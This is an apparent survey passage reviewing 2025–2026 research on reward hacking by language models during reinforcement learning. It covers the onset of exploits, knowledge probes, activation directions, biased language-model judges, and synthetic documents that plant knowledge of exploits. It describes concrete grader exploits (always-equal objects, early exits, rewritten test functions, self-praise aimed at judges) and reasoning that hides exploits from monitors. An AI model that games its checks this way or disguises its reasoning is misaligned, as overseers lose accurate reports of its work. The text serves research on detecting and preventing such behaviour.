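But the questions also point the model towards the answer. A competent programmer could work out the answer on the spot if shown a class whose equality method always returns "true" and asked how it could pass a test without solving the task.

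The scores may have risen during training because the model learned about its grader, because it learned to discuss tests in the specific terms that the scoring rules reward, or both. Comparisons between models give some support to the second explanation. After the same reinforcement learning, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B had a joint knowledge score of 0.82, against 0.65 for the base version. Yet its exploit rate was 0.48, within the study's range of 0.45 to 0.50 for base models of similar size. The paper suggests that safety training makes the model less likely to use what it knows. But instruction tuning also teaches a model to answer questions well, which would raise its score even if it knew no more about the grader.

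Another problem is that the questions are about "a limited proxy evaluator" in general, so a model could answer them from textbook knowledge of pytest without knowing anything about the particular tests it faces. Asking it to predict the actual grader's verdicts would be more informative, especially if the solutions included tricks that this grader blocks. Checking the predictions against real verdicts would also show whether the model had simply become suspicious of everything, which the joint score cannot show because it covers only exploits.

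### Forecasting exploitation from the joint score

The joint score is the share of exploits in the fixed set for which all three answers score at least 4:

$$\Phi_t = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[C_{i,t}\geq 4,\; P_{i,t}\geq 4,\; E_{i,t}\geq 4\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of exploits, and $C$, $P$ and $E$ are the scores at step $t$ for judging correctness, predicting acceptance and identifying the exploit. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

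Averaged over runs, the joint score passed 0.35 near step 124, and sustained exploitation came at step 164, a reported lead of 40 steps. The size of the lead depends on the threshold. Exploitation began within about 20 steps of the score reaching 0.55, but more than 60 steps after it reached 0.15. The paper calls 0.35 a descriptive threshold and reports the same order of events for nearby values. Engineers who wanted to use the score as an alarm would have to fix the threshold in advance, and the study does not test whether a threshold chosen on one set of runs works on another.

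A useful forecast must also add information beyond the current exploit rate. To test whether the joint score does this, Beigi and colleagues took 200 checkpoints from before sustained exploitation began and grouped them by exploit rate and joint score. The table gives the average exploit rate for each group 20 steps later.

| Current joint score | Exploit rate now below 5% | Exploit rate now in the middle group | Exploit rate now 15–30% |
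|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Middle | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| High | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

Checkpoints with high scores but little or no exploitation reached 0.37, overtaking those that had low scores but were already exploiting at 15 to 30 per cent, which reached only 0.25.

The first column alone would be weak evidence, because "below 5 per cent" covers very different starting points. If one checkpoint starts at 0.5 per cent and another at 4.9 per cent, and the log-odds of exploitation grow equally fast in both, the second will be at about 35 per cent when the first reaches 5 per cent. The difference between 0.05 and 0.37 could therefore come almost entirely from differences in exploit rate within the group.

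The quiet checkpoints with high scores overtook the others, which is harder to explain away. Their exploit rate rose from below 5 per cent to 37 per cent, an increase of at least 2.4 in log-odds. The checkpoints that started at 15 per cent or more reached 25 per cent, an increase of at most 0.64. Measured in log-odds, exploitation therefore grew at least 3.7 times as fast in the first group. The joint score, or something that rises with it, gave information about the speed of growth that the exploit rate did not.

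That something could be training time. The joint score rises steadily through a run, so quiet checkpoints with high scores will tend to come later. By then the model may have got as much reward as it can from honest solutions, leaving exploits as the main way to improve. Comparing checkpoints with the same training step and exploit rate would show whether the score adds any information beyond those two measures.

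That comparison needs several runs in which exploitation starts at different times. The paper averages its curves over an unstated number of runs, so it is unclear how much the lead varies. For eight training recipes, Deng and colleagues compared the median onset of exploitation in five runs with the median in five other runs of the same recipe, and the two differed by 24 per cent on average. Their models and exploits were different, but 24 per cent of 164 steps is 39 steps, about as long as the whole lead. The warning could still be reliable in each run if the knowledge score shifts earlier or later along with exploitation, but averaged curves cannot show whether the two shift together.

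### Changing the grader during training

If the model has learned how its grader works, its knowledge should change when the grader does. At about step 180, when the exploit rate was near 40 per cent and the joint score was 0.74, the researchers copied the model several times and continued training the copies with different rewards, without telling any of them about the change.

Three branches of the experiment each left one of the three tricks open and closed the other two. After 60 steps, the open trick accounted for 85 to 91 per cent of exploits in its branch, and models were using it at a rate of 49 to 61 per cent. When questioned, the models became better at identifying the open trick 12 to 17 steps before they began using it more.

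Beigi and colleagues describe this as retargeting, but selection would produce much the same concentration, because all three tricks had been available before the switch and only one still earned reward after it. The model's answers shifted before its behavior did, which is better evidence that knowledge played a role. But the model could find out about the change only through its scores. By the time its answers shifted, training was already rewarding the trick that still worked and not the other two, so the earlier shift in answers does not cleanly separate knowledge from habit.

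In another branch, the researchers switched to the intended reward. The exploit rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent within 20 steps and then to 3 per cent, while the joint score stayed near 0.73. The model stopped using most of its exploits but could still explain them. This also limits the score's use as a warning of exploitation. In the original run, a score that high at such a low exploit rate would have suggested that heavy exploitation would follow within 20 steps, but in this branch it did not follow while the grader stayed sound.

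When the researchers restored the flawed grader after 80 steps, the model returned to an exploit rate of 25 per cent in 22 steps. The paper compares this with the 164 steps that the original run needed and calls it a 7.5-fold acceleration. But the relapse began at 3 per cent, whereas the 164 steps include the time the original run took to reach that rate. The quiet checkpoints with high scores in the forecast table had climbed from below 5 per cent to 37 per cent in 20 steps, without any honest training beforehand. The relapse was therefore no faster than some first-time rises, and the exploits that survived honest training may be enough to explain it.

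With random rewards, the joint score instead fell over 70 steps from 0.74 to about 0.15, which Beigi and colleagues call the honest baseline, and the rate of exploit-like programs stayed between 4 and 7 per cent. They infer that the knowledge lasts only while the reward is consistent. Training on random rewards could also have made the model's answers vaguer in general, which alone would lower the score.

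### Removing the directions from the model

To test whether the model uses what the activation directions represent, the researchers removed them while it was working. For each component they chose one layer of the network and changed the activation $h$ there to

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\frac{v^{\top}h}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

where $v$ is the component's direction and $\alpha$ sets how much of it to take out. At $\alpha = 1$, nothing of the direction remains in the activation at that layer.

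Removing all three directions together lowered the exploit rate by 26 percentage points. Removing random directions, or directions fitted to shuffled labels, had a smaller effect. Accuracy on coding tasks without the evaluator fell only from 0.61 to 0.59, compared with a fall to 0.44 when a direction associated with coding success was removed. The drop in exploitation was therefore not simply a result of making the model worse at coding.

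Honest solutions did not replace all of the lost exploits, though. More programs failed the training tests, and fewer partly correct programs passed them. The directions seem to help the model get programs past the tests by any means, which is broader than knowing about the three tricks. Beigi and colleagues warn against treating the removal as a clean remedy.

The early activation results are also ambiguous. The score that tracks each direction averages over the whole fixed set, including the honest solutions. If training gradually moved all activations towards their pattern at step 200, the score would rise even if the model had not become any better at telling exploits from honest work.

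Engineers could not have used these directions at step 22 anyway, because finding them required a checkpoint from step 200. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) prepared a detector earlier. They fitted it to a model that did not yet exploit its grader, using invented examples of the same three tricks, and it worked on a later version that did. But their detector recognises an exploit as the model develops it, and does not predict how the training run will go.

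### Model size, family and instruction tuning

The same training had little effect on the smallest model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, which ended with a joint score of 0.10 and an exploit rate of 8 per cent. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 0.62 and 48 per cent, and the 14-billion-parameter model reached 0.78 and 65 per cent. The paper's interpretation is that neither the knowledge nor the exploitation develops below a certain model size.

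Instruction tuning may partly explain the gap between the two larger models. The 7-billion-parameter figure of 0.62 matches the paper's score for the base version, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.74, close to the larger model's 0.78. The study also lists a 32-billion-parameter model but reports no result for it, so it is unclear whether the trend continues.

Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, OLMo and Llama 3 families had similar joint scores of 0.60 to 0.65, so the effect is not limited to Qwen or to models trained mainly on code. All of these comparisons come from the end of training. They show that knowledge and exploitation tend to occur together across models, but not which came first in the other families or whether the 40-step lead holds there.

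### Other experiments with the same weaknesses

Nobody appears to have repeated the study's measurements, but other groups have trained models on CodeContests problems with the same three tricks available. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a March 2026 paper by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that models without hints or special preparation never used the tricks before reinforcement learning. The team therefore told the models about the tricks, either in the prompt or by training them on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the tricks.

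After the document training, two OLMo models learned to exploit during reinforcement learning, but two models from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS family did not, even though they knew about the weaknesses. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also reports unexpected difficulty in getting models to exploit through reinforcement learning. The group suspects this is related to how poorly Qwen 3 models generalize exploiting from one coding problem to another.

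The study with the most similar models is *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Duke University. It used the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen coder, among others, and also supplied knowledge of the tricks in prompts or documents. All four models learned to exploit the grader. The researchers then tested whether exploits spread when other models saw the trained models' code. Versions that had gone through reinforcement learning without the documents spread almost none. They may have learned few exploits, which would explain the result, but the test did not measure how often they exploited the grader themselves.

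Larger models can discover exploits unaided. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a much more varied set of coding environments without telling them about any exploits. Both models found exploits fairly easily, including always-equal objects and early exits. The curriculum, designed to encourage exploration, may have helped. The discovery in Beigi and colleagues' study is therefore plausible, but it seems to depend on details of the model and the training that nobody has yet identified.

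The study's broadest claim is that knowledge of the grader gives warning of bad behaviour far from coding. Across checkpoints, the joint score accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, and it began to rise about 45 steps before those answers did. Both quantities increase over a run, so a strong correlation is not surprising. Yudelson and Ivanov's models came to exploit the grader frequently but showed essentially no other misalignment, and Golechha and colleagues found such misalignment only inconsistently.

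Hu and colleagues also questioned their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model after training in which its prompt described the tricks. The model still identified the tricks as reward hacks, but it described its own use of them as a way of preventing reward hacking. This suggests that models don't always come to admit what they are doing as training goes on, and that a wrong account of an exploit in the chain of thought does not prove that the model can't recognise it as a reward hack.

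## Experiments in which models reach exploits by trial and error

Beigi and colleagues found that knowledge of the grader grew before exploitation became frequent. In two other experiments from 2026, the simplest explanation is instead that the models did things they already tended to do, some of these happened to score well, and training made those common. Wu and Tang ran one with models that could alter their own tests. In the other, Wang and colleagues built a weakness into a language-model judge and recorded when a model began to exploit it.

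### Failing, retreating and returning

Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini, which has about 4 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B on programming problems from LeetCode. Both models date from late 2024, before developers routinely used reinforcement learning with automatic graders to finish their models, so any exploitation should have come from the experiment rather than from earlier training of the same kind. The models had write access to `run_tests`, the function that checked their solutions. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 256 rollouts per step.

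The models' first attempts at rewriting failed. They turned to solving the problems honestly around steps 10 to 25, then went back to rewriting and succeeded. Wu and Tang reproduced this pattern with five random seeds. On test problems where the models had write access, the trained Phi-4-mini exploited the tests 99.9 per cent of the time and Llama 78.9 per cent.

An attempt by Phi-4-mini at step 5 shows how the early rewrites went wrong. The problem was to decide whether two strings are exactly one edit apart. The model wrote a solution, followed by a test function with three checks and a last line that prints "All tests passed". The third check wrongly requires that "abc" and "abdc" not be one edit apart. Inserting a "d" turns the first into the second, so even a correct solution would fail this check. The model's answer failed its own tests and earned a reward of 0.5. A successful rewrite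 at step 100, which earned 3.5, does little more than print the success message inside an unnecessary error handler.

Nothing in the step-5 answer suggests an attempt to cheat. Programmers often write tests to go with their code, and a model trained on that code may do the same. Wu and Tang still count such answers as failed hacks because the answers replace the grader's tests.

### Why the models returned to rewriting

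Wu and Tang argue that the models returned to rewriting because they got too little reward from solving problems honestly. The problems were hard for models of this size, which limited that reward. Even after 200 steps of training without write access, Phi-4-mini solved only 15.2 per cent of the LeetCode test problems and Llama 6.8 per cent. Wu and Tang also ran experiments that capped the reward for correct solutions, which confirmed that the move from honest solving to successful exploitation depends on how scarce that reward is.

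Selection would also produce this. When problems are harder or honest reward is capped, exploits outscore honest attempts by a wider average margin, and in the replicator equation a wider margin makes the exploit spread faster.

Wu and Tang also suggest that the retreat taught the models what passes, though other evidence from the study makes this doubtful. If they are right, the models gained some knowledge of the grader before they exploited it successfully, which would partly support the knowledge-first account.

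The successful exploit required very little new knowledge. The step-5 test function already printed a success message at the end, so deleting its three checks would have left a function that passes no matter what the real tests contain. A model that varies its answers at random will sometimes leave the checks out.

The models trained without write access provide a more direct test. They spent 200 steps solving tasks honestly, compared with about 15 during the retreat, so they had far more opportunity to learn what passes the tests. When Wu and Tang then gave them write access, Phi-4-mini exploited the tests in 2.5 per cent of answers and Llama in 1.9 per cent. Honest practice alone evidently did not produce frequent exploitation. It might still have taught the models something they had no habit of using, since training had never rewarded them for rewriting tests.

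Even those low rates give training plenty of successful exploits to reinforce. At 256 rollouts per step, a rate of 2 per cent produces about five per step. The rate during the first steps of the original runs may have been different, but the models could clearly produce successful exploits without having been rewarded for them before.

The dip can also occur without the model learning about the grader. Suppose that half of a model's early answers contain rewritten tests that fail, one in a thousand contains rewritten tests that always pass, and the rest are honest attempts. Failing rewrites become rarer because they score worse than honest attempts, while passing rewrites score better and become more common, though from a very low starting share. If the log-odds of failing rewrites against honest attempts fall by 0.3 per step, and those of passing rewrites rise by 0.25, the shares change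 as follows.

| Step | Failing rewrites | Passing rewrites | All rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 2.3% | 7% |
| 15 | 1.0% | 7.8% | 9% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 23% | 23% |
| 25 | under 0.1% | 51% | 51% |

Rewriting seems to disappear and then return in a cleverer form, although each kind of answer has only become steadily more or less common. The rates in this example were invented to match the observed timing, so it shows only that selection can produce such a dip. A better test would be to count the rewrites without checks in the first ten steps of the real runs. If they were already present and becoming more common, the models probably learned little that they needed from the retreat. Wu and Tang's suggestion would look much stronger if these rewrites appeared only after the retreat.

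### A similar loophole without the early failures

Early failure is not a necessary stage. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) used Qwen3-4B and nearly the same loophole, also with LeetCode problems, 200 steps, 256 rollouts per step and the same learning rate. The prompt included the test function's name but not the fact that the model could replace the function.

Before training, the model exploited the tests or tried to in 0.09 per cent of answers. It discovered the loophole after about 80 to 100 training steps, and failed or unnecessary attempts rose together with successful exploits. By the end, it exploited the tests in about 79 per cent of answers to evaluation problems. In another 14 per cent, it solved the problem correctly but replaced the tests anyway. In some runs, these correct answers became rarer towards the end, as the model stopped solving problems it could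 have solved.

Even at the low starting rate, 256 rollouts per step would produce roughly one attempt or exploit every four steps, or about 18 over 80 steps if the rate stayed constant. If some of these succeeded, training could reinforce them. The low starting rate may also explain why this model took longer than Wu and Tang's models, which were rewriting their tests from the outset. The models and prompts also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the starting rate.

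Trial and error can also lead to exploits when a model's weights do not change. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had three models, including gpt-5-codex and claude-sonnet-4.6, play Wordle in series of ten games, with memory carried over between games. The models could find the hidden solution in the environment. They often needed several games, including some losses, before their first exploit, and after that they almost always repeated it. Memory played the role that reinforcement plays in training. After its first success, a model had a record of the trick in its memory, so knowledge could easily explain the repetition even if exploration led to the discovery.

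### What the models' activations tracked

Wu and Tang also looked for three concepts in their models' activations: taking a shortcut, deception and awareness of being evaluated. The shortcut direction tracked exploitation closely, with an AUROC of 0.97. Deception scores rose only modestly in both models, and the scores for exploits overlapped considerably with those for other answers. Evaluation awareness scores rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and stayed largely flat in Llama, although Llama eventually exploited the tests in most of its answers.

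The direction for evaluation awareness comes from pairs of sentences about being watched or judged. In one pair, the speaker of the first sentence describes a task as a test and resolves to perform for the observer, while the speaker of the second is interested in the problem regardless of who is watching. A model can know that an empty test function always passes without representing anything about an observer, so the weak result for this direction doesn't show that the models knew little about their grader.

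The shortcut direction does not measure grader knowledge either. In one of its pairs, both sentences mention a metric that rewards closing support tickets. The first describes a plan to close tickets without fixing anything, and the second describes a plan to fix the underlying problem. Subtracting one from the other largely cancels what they share, including the fact that a metric exists and what it counts. The remainder is closer to a decision to game the metric, which might well be active in an exploiting model regardless of how it found the exploit.

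Wu and Tang tested whether the signal could be useful by reducing the training advantage of rollouts with high shortcut scores. The table gives the exploit rates at the end of training for this method and two alternatives.

| Method | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Suppressing the shortcut direction during generation | 72.3% | 53.4% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 23.6% |
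| Reduced advantage for high shortcut scores | 24.9% | 15.1% |

Reducing the advantage worked best, but this is weak evidence about how the models produced exploits, because any accurate detector could be used to make exploits less rewarding. The language-model judge did nearly as well without using the activations. Suppressing the direction is more informative because it interferes with the model's own processing. It removed between a quarter and a third of the exploits, while the share of LeetCode problems solved honestly rose from 1.2 to 6.1 per cent for Phi-4-mini and from 1.9 to 3.0 per cent for Llama. So something the direction captures seems to contribute to exploitation. Most exploits remained, and Wu and Tang think this is because training can produce exploits that don't depend on the blocked direction.

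The shortcut score rises and falls with the exploit rate, so it identifies exploits as they happen but does not give early warning of them.

### A judge with a known weakness

A test function that always passes is easy to recognise. Language-model judges have subtler weaknesses, and often several at once, so it can be hard to tell which one a model is exploiting or when it began. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by adding a weakness of their own. In their environment, called CHERRL, one judge scores an answer against a rubric, and a second judge checks only whether the answer has a chosen feature. The training score combines the two:

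$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha b$$

Here $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the first judge's score, which serves as the intended reward, and $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The main runs used $\alpha = 0.5$, so an answer with an intended reward of 0.4 could score 0.9 by including the feature. Both judges ran on the same model, Qwen3.5-27B. To check the first judge, two of the researchers scored answers from 24 training steps by hand. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

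The model in training, Qwen3-4B, answered either medical questions from the HealthBench dataset or requests from VerInstruct, which tests whether models follow instructions. The four features were particular words or phrases (such as "empower" on VerInstruct and "feel free" on HealthBench), a warm or polite tone, self-praise and a rigid three-part format. The model came to exploit six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset.

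The researchers dated onset by requiring the feature to add a minimum amount to the average score and to appear in a minimum share of near-perfect answers. They varied the first threshold from 0.08 to 0.12 and the second from 15 to 30 per cent, and the ranges in the table show how far onset moved as a result. The odds ratio in the last column measures the association between the feature and answer quality early in training.

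| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset (range) | Odds ratio, first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |

Even with the uncertainty in dating, self-praise took hold several hundred steps after the rewarded words on both datasets.

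### Predicting which weakness a model will find first

Wang and colleagues explain these differences by how well each feature fitted with good answers before exploitation began. Count an answer as good if its unbiased score is above 0.5, and let $g$ be the share of good answers that have the feature and $w$ the share of poor answers that have it. The odds ratio divides the odds of the feature among good answers by its odds among poor ones:

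$$\text{OR} = \frac{g/(1-g)}{w/(1-w)}$$

Suppose the model gives 400 good answers and 600 poor ones during the first 60 steps, and praises itself in 20 of the good ones and 54 of the poor ones. The odds of self-praise are 20 to 380 among good answers, or 0.053, and 54 to 546 among poor answers, or 0.099. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.53, the value the study reports for self-praise on VerInstruct. A ratio below 1 means that self-praise was more common in poor answers than in good ones.

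Within each dataset, features with higher ratios took hold earlier. Each dataset has three features, so a random order would produce this pattern one time in six for one dataset and one time in 36 for both. The pattern is less consistent across datasets, since two HealthBench features took hold before the rewarded words on VerInstruct, which have the highest ratio.

Additional runs with different bonuses suggest that small differences between the ratios mean little. For the rewarded words on HealthBench, the ratio was 0.79 with a bonus of 0.3, 0.91 with a bonus of 0.5 and 0.87 with a bonus of 1. That spread is as large as the difference between words and tone in the main runs. Only self-praise has a ratio clearly different from the others, so the safest conclusion is that models take longer to adopt features that usually accompany poor answers.

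As the bonus rose from 0.3 to 1, onset for the rewarded words on HealthBench moved from step 133 to step 70, even though the odds ratio did not rise steadily. Selection would produce this earlier onset, because a larger bonus gives answers with the rewarded feature a bigger advantage.

The odds ratio also doesn't account for how common a feature is. In the worked example, 27 per cent of self-praising answers are good, compared with 41 per cent of the others. If good answers scored 1 and poor ones 0, self-praising answers would score 0.14 lower on average but earn a bonus of 0.5, for a net gain of 0.36. Under the replicator equation, a feature with that gain would take about 1.4 times as long to spread as one that gained the full 0.5, if both started equally common. But self-praise took about four times as long as the rewarded words on VerInstruct, and five times as long on HealthBench. The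 example's numbers are invented, but they suggest that the negative association between self-praise and good answers explains only part of the delay. Self-praise may also have been rare at the start.

A low ratio may indicate how much damage an exploit will do. After training without a bonus, the model scored 47.4 on HealthBench. It scored 44.4 after learning to use the rewarded words, 43.2 after learning the tone and 36.1 after learning to praise itself. Self-praise also did the most harm on VerInstruct, as measured by a separate test of instruction following.

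### Weaknesses the model never found

The model never exploited the tone bonus on VerInstruct or the format bonus on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that each feature was too rare in its setting for the model to discover the reward before the run ended.

Tone is the more revealing case, because on HealthBench it was the first feature the model exploited, at step 68. The model, the judges and the size of the bonus were the same on both datasets. A kind closing remark is natural after medical advice but unusual after, for example, a list with strict formatting rules. The model could write such remarks, and succeeded in 98.67 per cent of 300 attempts when the researchers asked for the tone directly. If it almost never used the tone on VerInstruct without being asked, training had nothing to reinforce, just as a small model in *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*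 never found a bug planted in its arithmetic grader without help.

The model's ability to produce a rewarded behaviour mattered more after onset. When asked, it produced the rewarded words every time and self-praise 95 per cent of the time, but the three-part format only 66 per cent of the time. On HealthBench, the share of answers using the rewarded words rose from 20 to 60 per cent in 18 steps, while on VerInstruct the share using the format took 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 per cent. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1 brought the rewarded words to 60 per cent 68 steps sooner but barely changed when the format reached 30 per cent. The difficulty of writing in the format seems to have held the model back, and a larger reward could do little about that.

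The order of discovery is also weak evidence against the prior-knowledge account. Researchers had already described self-praise as a way to win over language-model judges, so a model using textbook knowledge about judges might have tried it early. But self-praise was the last feature the model exploited on both datasets. A model with 4 billion parameters, though, may not have known about this weakness, or may not have connected it with its own training.

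### Warning signs in ordinary outputs

Neither research team asked its models what they knew about the grader. Phi-4-mini may have been able to explain at step 0 that a test function without checks always passes, as one might expect of a model trained on code. Qwen3-4B may have formed some representation of the judge's preferences as its scores changed. Selection can explain most of the behaviour in both experiments without such knowledge, but the knowledge may still have played a role. One way to find out would be to put Beigi and colleagues' direct questions to Wu and Tang's checkpoints from before, during and after the retreat.

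Engineers may not need to settle this to get a warning. In Wu and Tang's runs, a text search for new definitions of `run_tests` would have revealed the problem in the first steps, well before successful exploits were common. But the number of matches would have fallen during the retreat, just when passing rewrites may have been spreading, and engineers might have concluded that training was correcting the problem. They would avoid this mistake by counting the rewrites that contain no real checks.

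The same search would have given much less warning in *Steering RL Training*, where attempts were extremely rare at first and later rose along with successful exploits. Many early attempts are therefore a reason to fix the grader, but it may still be exploitable when early attempts are few.

The odds ratio can raise concern about a judge's preferences before the model exploits them, but only if engineers already suspect a particular feature and have an unbiased measure of quality. Wang and colleagues' log-reading detector needs neither, but it looks for exploitation that has already started. The odds ratio also gives the least warning where it predicts the fastest discovery. Measured over the first 60 steps, it would have been available 418 steps before the onset of self-praise on VerInstruct, but only 8 steps before the onset of the polite tone on HealthBench.

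## Experiments that give a model beliefs about its grader

In the training runs described so far, the models' knowledge of their graders changed along with everything else about them. Beigi and colleagues found that their knowledge score and the exploit rate rose together. Knowledge could have led to exploitation, exploitation could have taught the model about the grader, or longer training could have increased both. More checkpoints from the same run cannot separate these possibilities, but an experiment can, because the researchers choose which models get the knowledge. If they give it to one of two copies of a model, train both in the same way, and find that only the informed copy comes to exploit the grader, they can attribute the difference to the knowledge.

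Researchers give a model knowledge of its grader by stating it in the prompt or by finetuning the model on synthetic documents. Some studies describe exploits that would work, while others describe only what the grader prefers and leave the response up to the model.

### Describing exploits before reinforcement learning

The best-known experiment of this kind is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). It mainly tested whether models that learn to exploit their graders also become misaligned in other ways, so the researchers first needed models that exploited. According to Golechha and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers described exploits either in the prompt or in synthetic documents, then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training. The tasks could be exploited with the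 three tricks in Beigi and colleagues' study: always-equal objects, early exits and altered test reports. The models began exploiting the tasks during reinforcement learning.

Planting information seems to have been necessary in practice. Yudelson and Ivanov report, second-hand and without figures, that Anthropic had a very hard time getting Claude to find exploits without documents or prompts.

In the open-model replication by Golechha and colleagues, models mentioned the three tricks in 25 to 30 per cent of answers to general questions about reward hacking after document training, compared with 0 to 7 per cent for the original models. The trained models had learned about the tricks, but without hints in the prompt they still used them extremely rarely before reinforcement learning. The results after reinforcement learning depended on the model and on how it had received the knowledge.

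| Source of knowledge | OLMo 7B and 32B | GPT-OSS 20B and 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Learned to exploit | Learned to exploit, though 120B less consistently |
| Documents only | Learned to exploit | Did not learn to exploit |
| Documents and prompt | Learned to exploit | Learned to exploit |

The OLMo models learned from documents alone only after the team increased the number of rollouts per prompt and loosened a limit on how far one update can raise the probability of unlikely text. Both changes favour rare behaviour, which suggests that the documents had made exploits possible but still uncommon. The team does not report a reinforcement learning run that used neither documents nor hints, so it is unclear from the replication whether the OLMo models would have found the tricks unaided, or how much later.

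Planted knowledge could matter just by making the first exploits more likely, after which selection would make them common. Suppose documents raise the chance of an exploit from one in a million rollouts to one in ten thousand. At 512 rollouts per step, the uninformed model would produce an exploit about once in 2,000 steps, so a run of a few hundred steps would probably contain none. The informed model would produce one about every 20 steps. Under the idealised GRPO equation used earlier, with $k = 0.05$, the time to a 50 per cent exploit rate would fall from about 40,000 steps to about 4,000. The planted knowledge would then determine whether a run of realistic length ends in exploitation, even if the model stopped using that knowledge once the habit had formed.

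Something besides knowledge also seems to affect which exploit a model uses. All four models in the Meta and Duke study by Hu and colleagues learned to exploit the grader after reading documents about the same three tricks, but Gemma and Llama mostly used early exits, while the larger Qwen model mostly altered the test reports. The models' existing tendencies, or chance early in training, must therefore have influenced which trick each one used most.

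Runs with planted knowledge also help to check monitoring, because the researchers know what the model has been told. In the Meta and Duke study, the written reasoning hid or disguised the trick in about 30 per cent of exploits by the two Qwen models and in nearly all exploits by Llama and Gemma. One training setting may affect this. Golechha and colleagues found that OLMo models trained with a stronger penalty for drifting away from the starting model more often wrote about solving the problem honestly and then submitted an exploit, though they made this comparison in only a few runs.

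### Knowing about an exploit without using it

EleutherAI tried to get models to exploit graders through reinforcement learning without telling them to look for exploits. It built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader and put clues to each weakness in the problem descriptions, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, so that a model could in principle work out the exploit. Yet Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one run, the difference between the scores from the flawed grader and a secure one grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Part of that difference came from honest programs with bugs that the flawed grader missed.

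The group then finetuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 per cent of them. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still exploited the grader in about 25 per cent of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5 per cent. Because the two models were about equally able to find the weaknesses, direct questions like Beigi and colleagues' could easily give them the same score despite this difference in behaviour.

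Encouraging a model to exploit its grader can make it do so sooner, even when its knowledge stays the same. Golechha and colleagues trained OLMo 7B with six versions of a prompt that described the tricks, ranging from one that asked the model to use them to one that prohibited it. The model learned to exploit under all six, soonest when the prompt encouraged it. They ran each version only once, so the exact order could be partly due to chance.

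In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to reveal weaknesses to developers. They then gave it coding problems with incorrect tests, which an honest solution would fail. The model learned to exploit faster and more reliably than one not trained on the documents, and nearly every run was exploiting after 10 to 15 of the 24 training steps. Both models' prompts contained hints about the exploits, so the documents may have sped up learning more by presenting reward hacking as helpful than by adding facts, although Jose and Stastny credit both.

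Documents can change a model's behaviour even without describing a usable exploit. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained Anthropic models on stories and articles about whether Claude tends to reward hack. In the largest model, documents saying that it does raised the rate of reward hacking on a set of everyday tasks from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent, while documents saying that it doesn't lowered the rate to 3.5 per cent. The documents taught the model nothing about a particular grader, so it may simply have been acting more like the Claude they described.

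The effect on outright tampering was much smaller. When a prompt showed another Anthropic model how it could replace its Python tests, training on documents in favour of reward hacking raised the rate of attempts from 0.02 to 0.09 per cent. Further realistic training brought the rate back to about zero. But planted tendencies can return. In a separate experiment, ordinary supervised training left reward-seeking very rare. Reinforcement learning that encouraged exploitation then made every model exploit more, but those previously trained on documents in favour of reward hacking became much more reward-seeking than the rest.

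### A few exploits in the training examples

Many developers first train a model to imitate answers from a stronger one, and some of those answers may contain exploits. Khalifa and colleagues used their arithmetic puzzles to test what happens after this training. They collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. In roughly 190 of these (1.2 per cent), o4-mini had cheated, for example by making the checking function accept every answer.

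Only two of eight models learned to exploit during reinforcement learning without this imitation stage. When it was added, most of the others learned to exploit within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached an exploit rate of 96 per cent in the final evaluation. When the researchers removed the cheating answers and repeated the training, its exploit rate stayed near zero and it solved about 78 per cent of the puzzles. This comparison isolates the effect of the cheating answers better than comparing models with and without an imitation stage, because little else changes.

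The proportion of cheating answers mattered as well as their number. In a second experiment, the researchers fixed the imitation data at 2,000 answers and made 5, 10 or 20 per cent of them exploits. Higher proportions led to earlier exploitation in all three models tested. Llama 3.2 3B's exploitation rate had stayed below 20 per cent after training on about 190 exploits in the larger dataset, but it reached about 80 per cent with only 100 exploits among the 2,000 answers.

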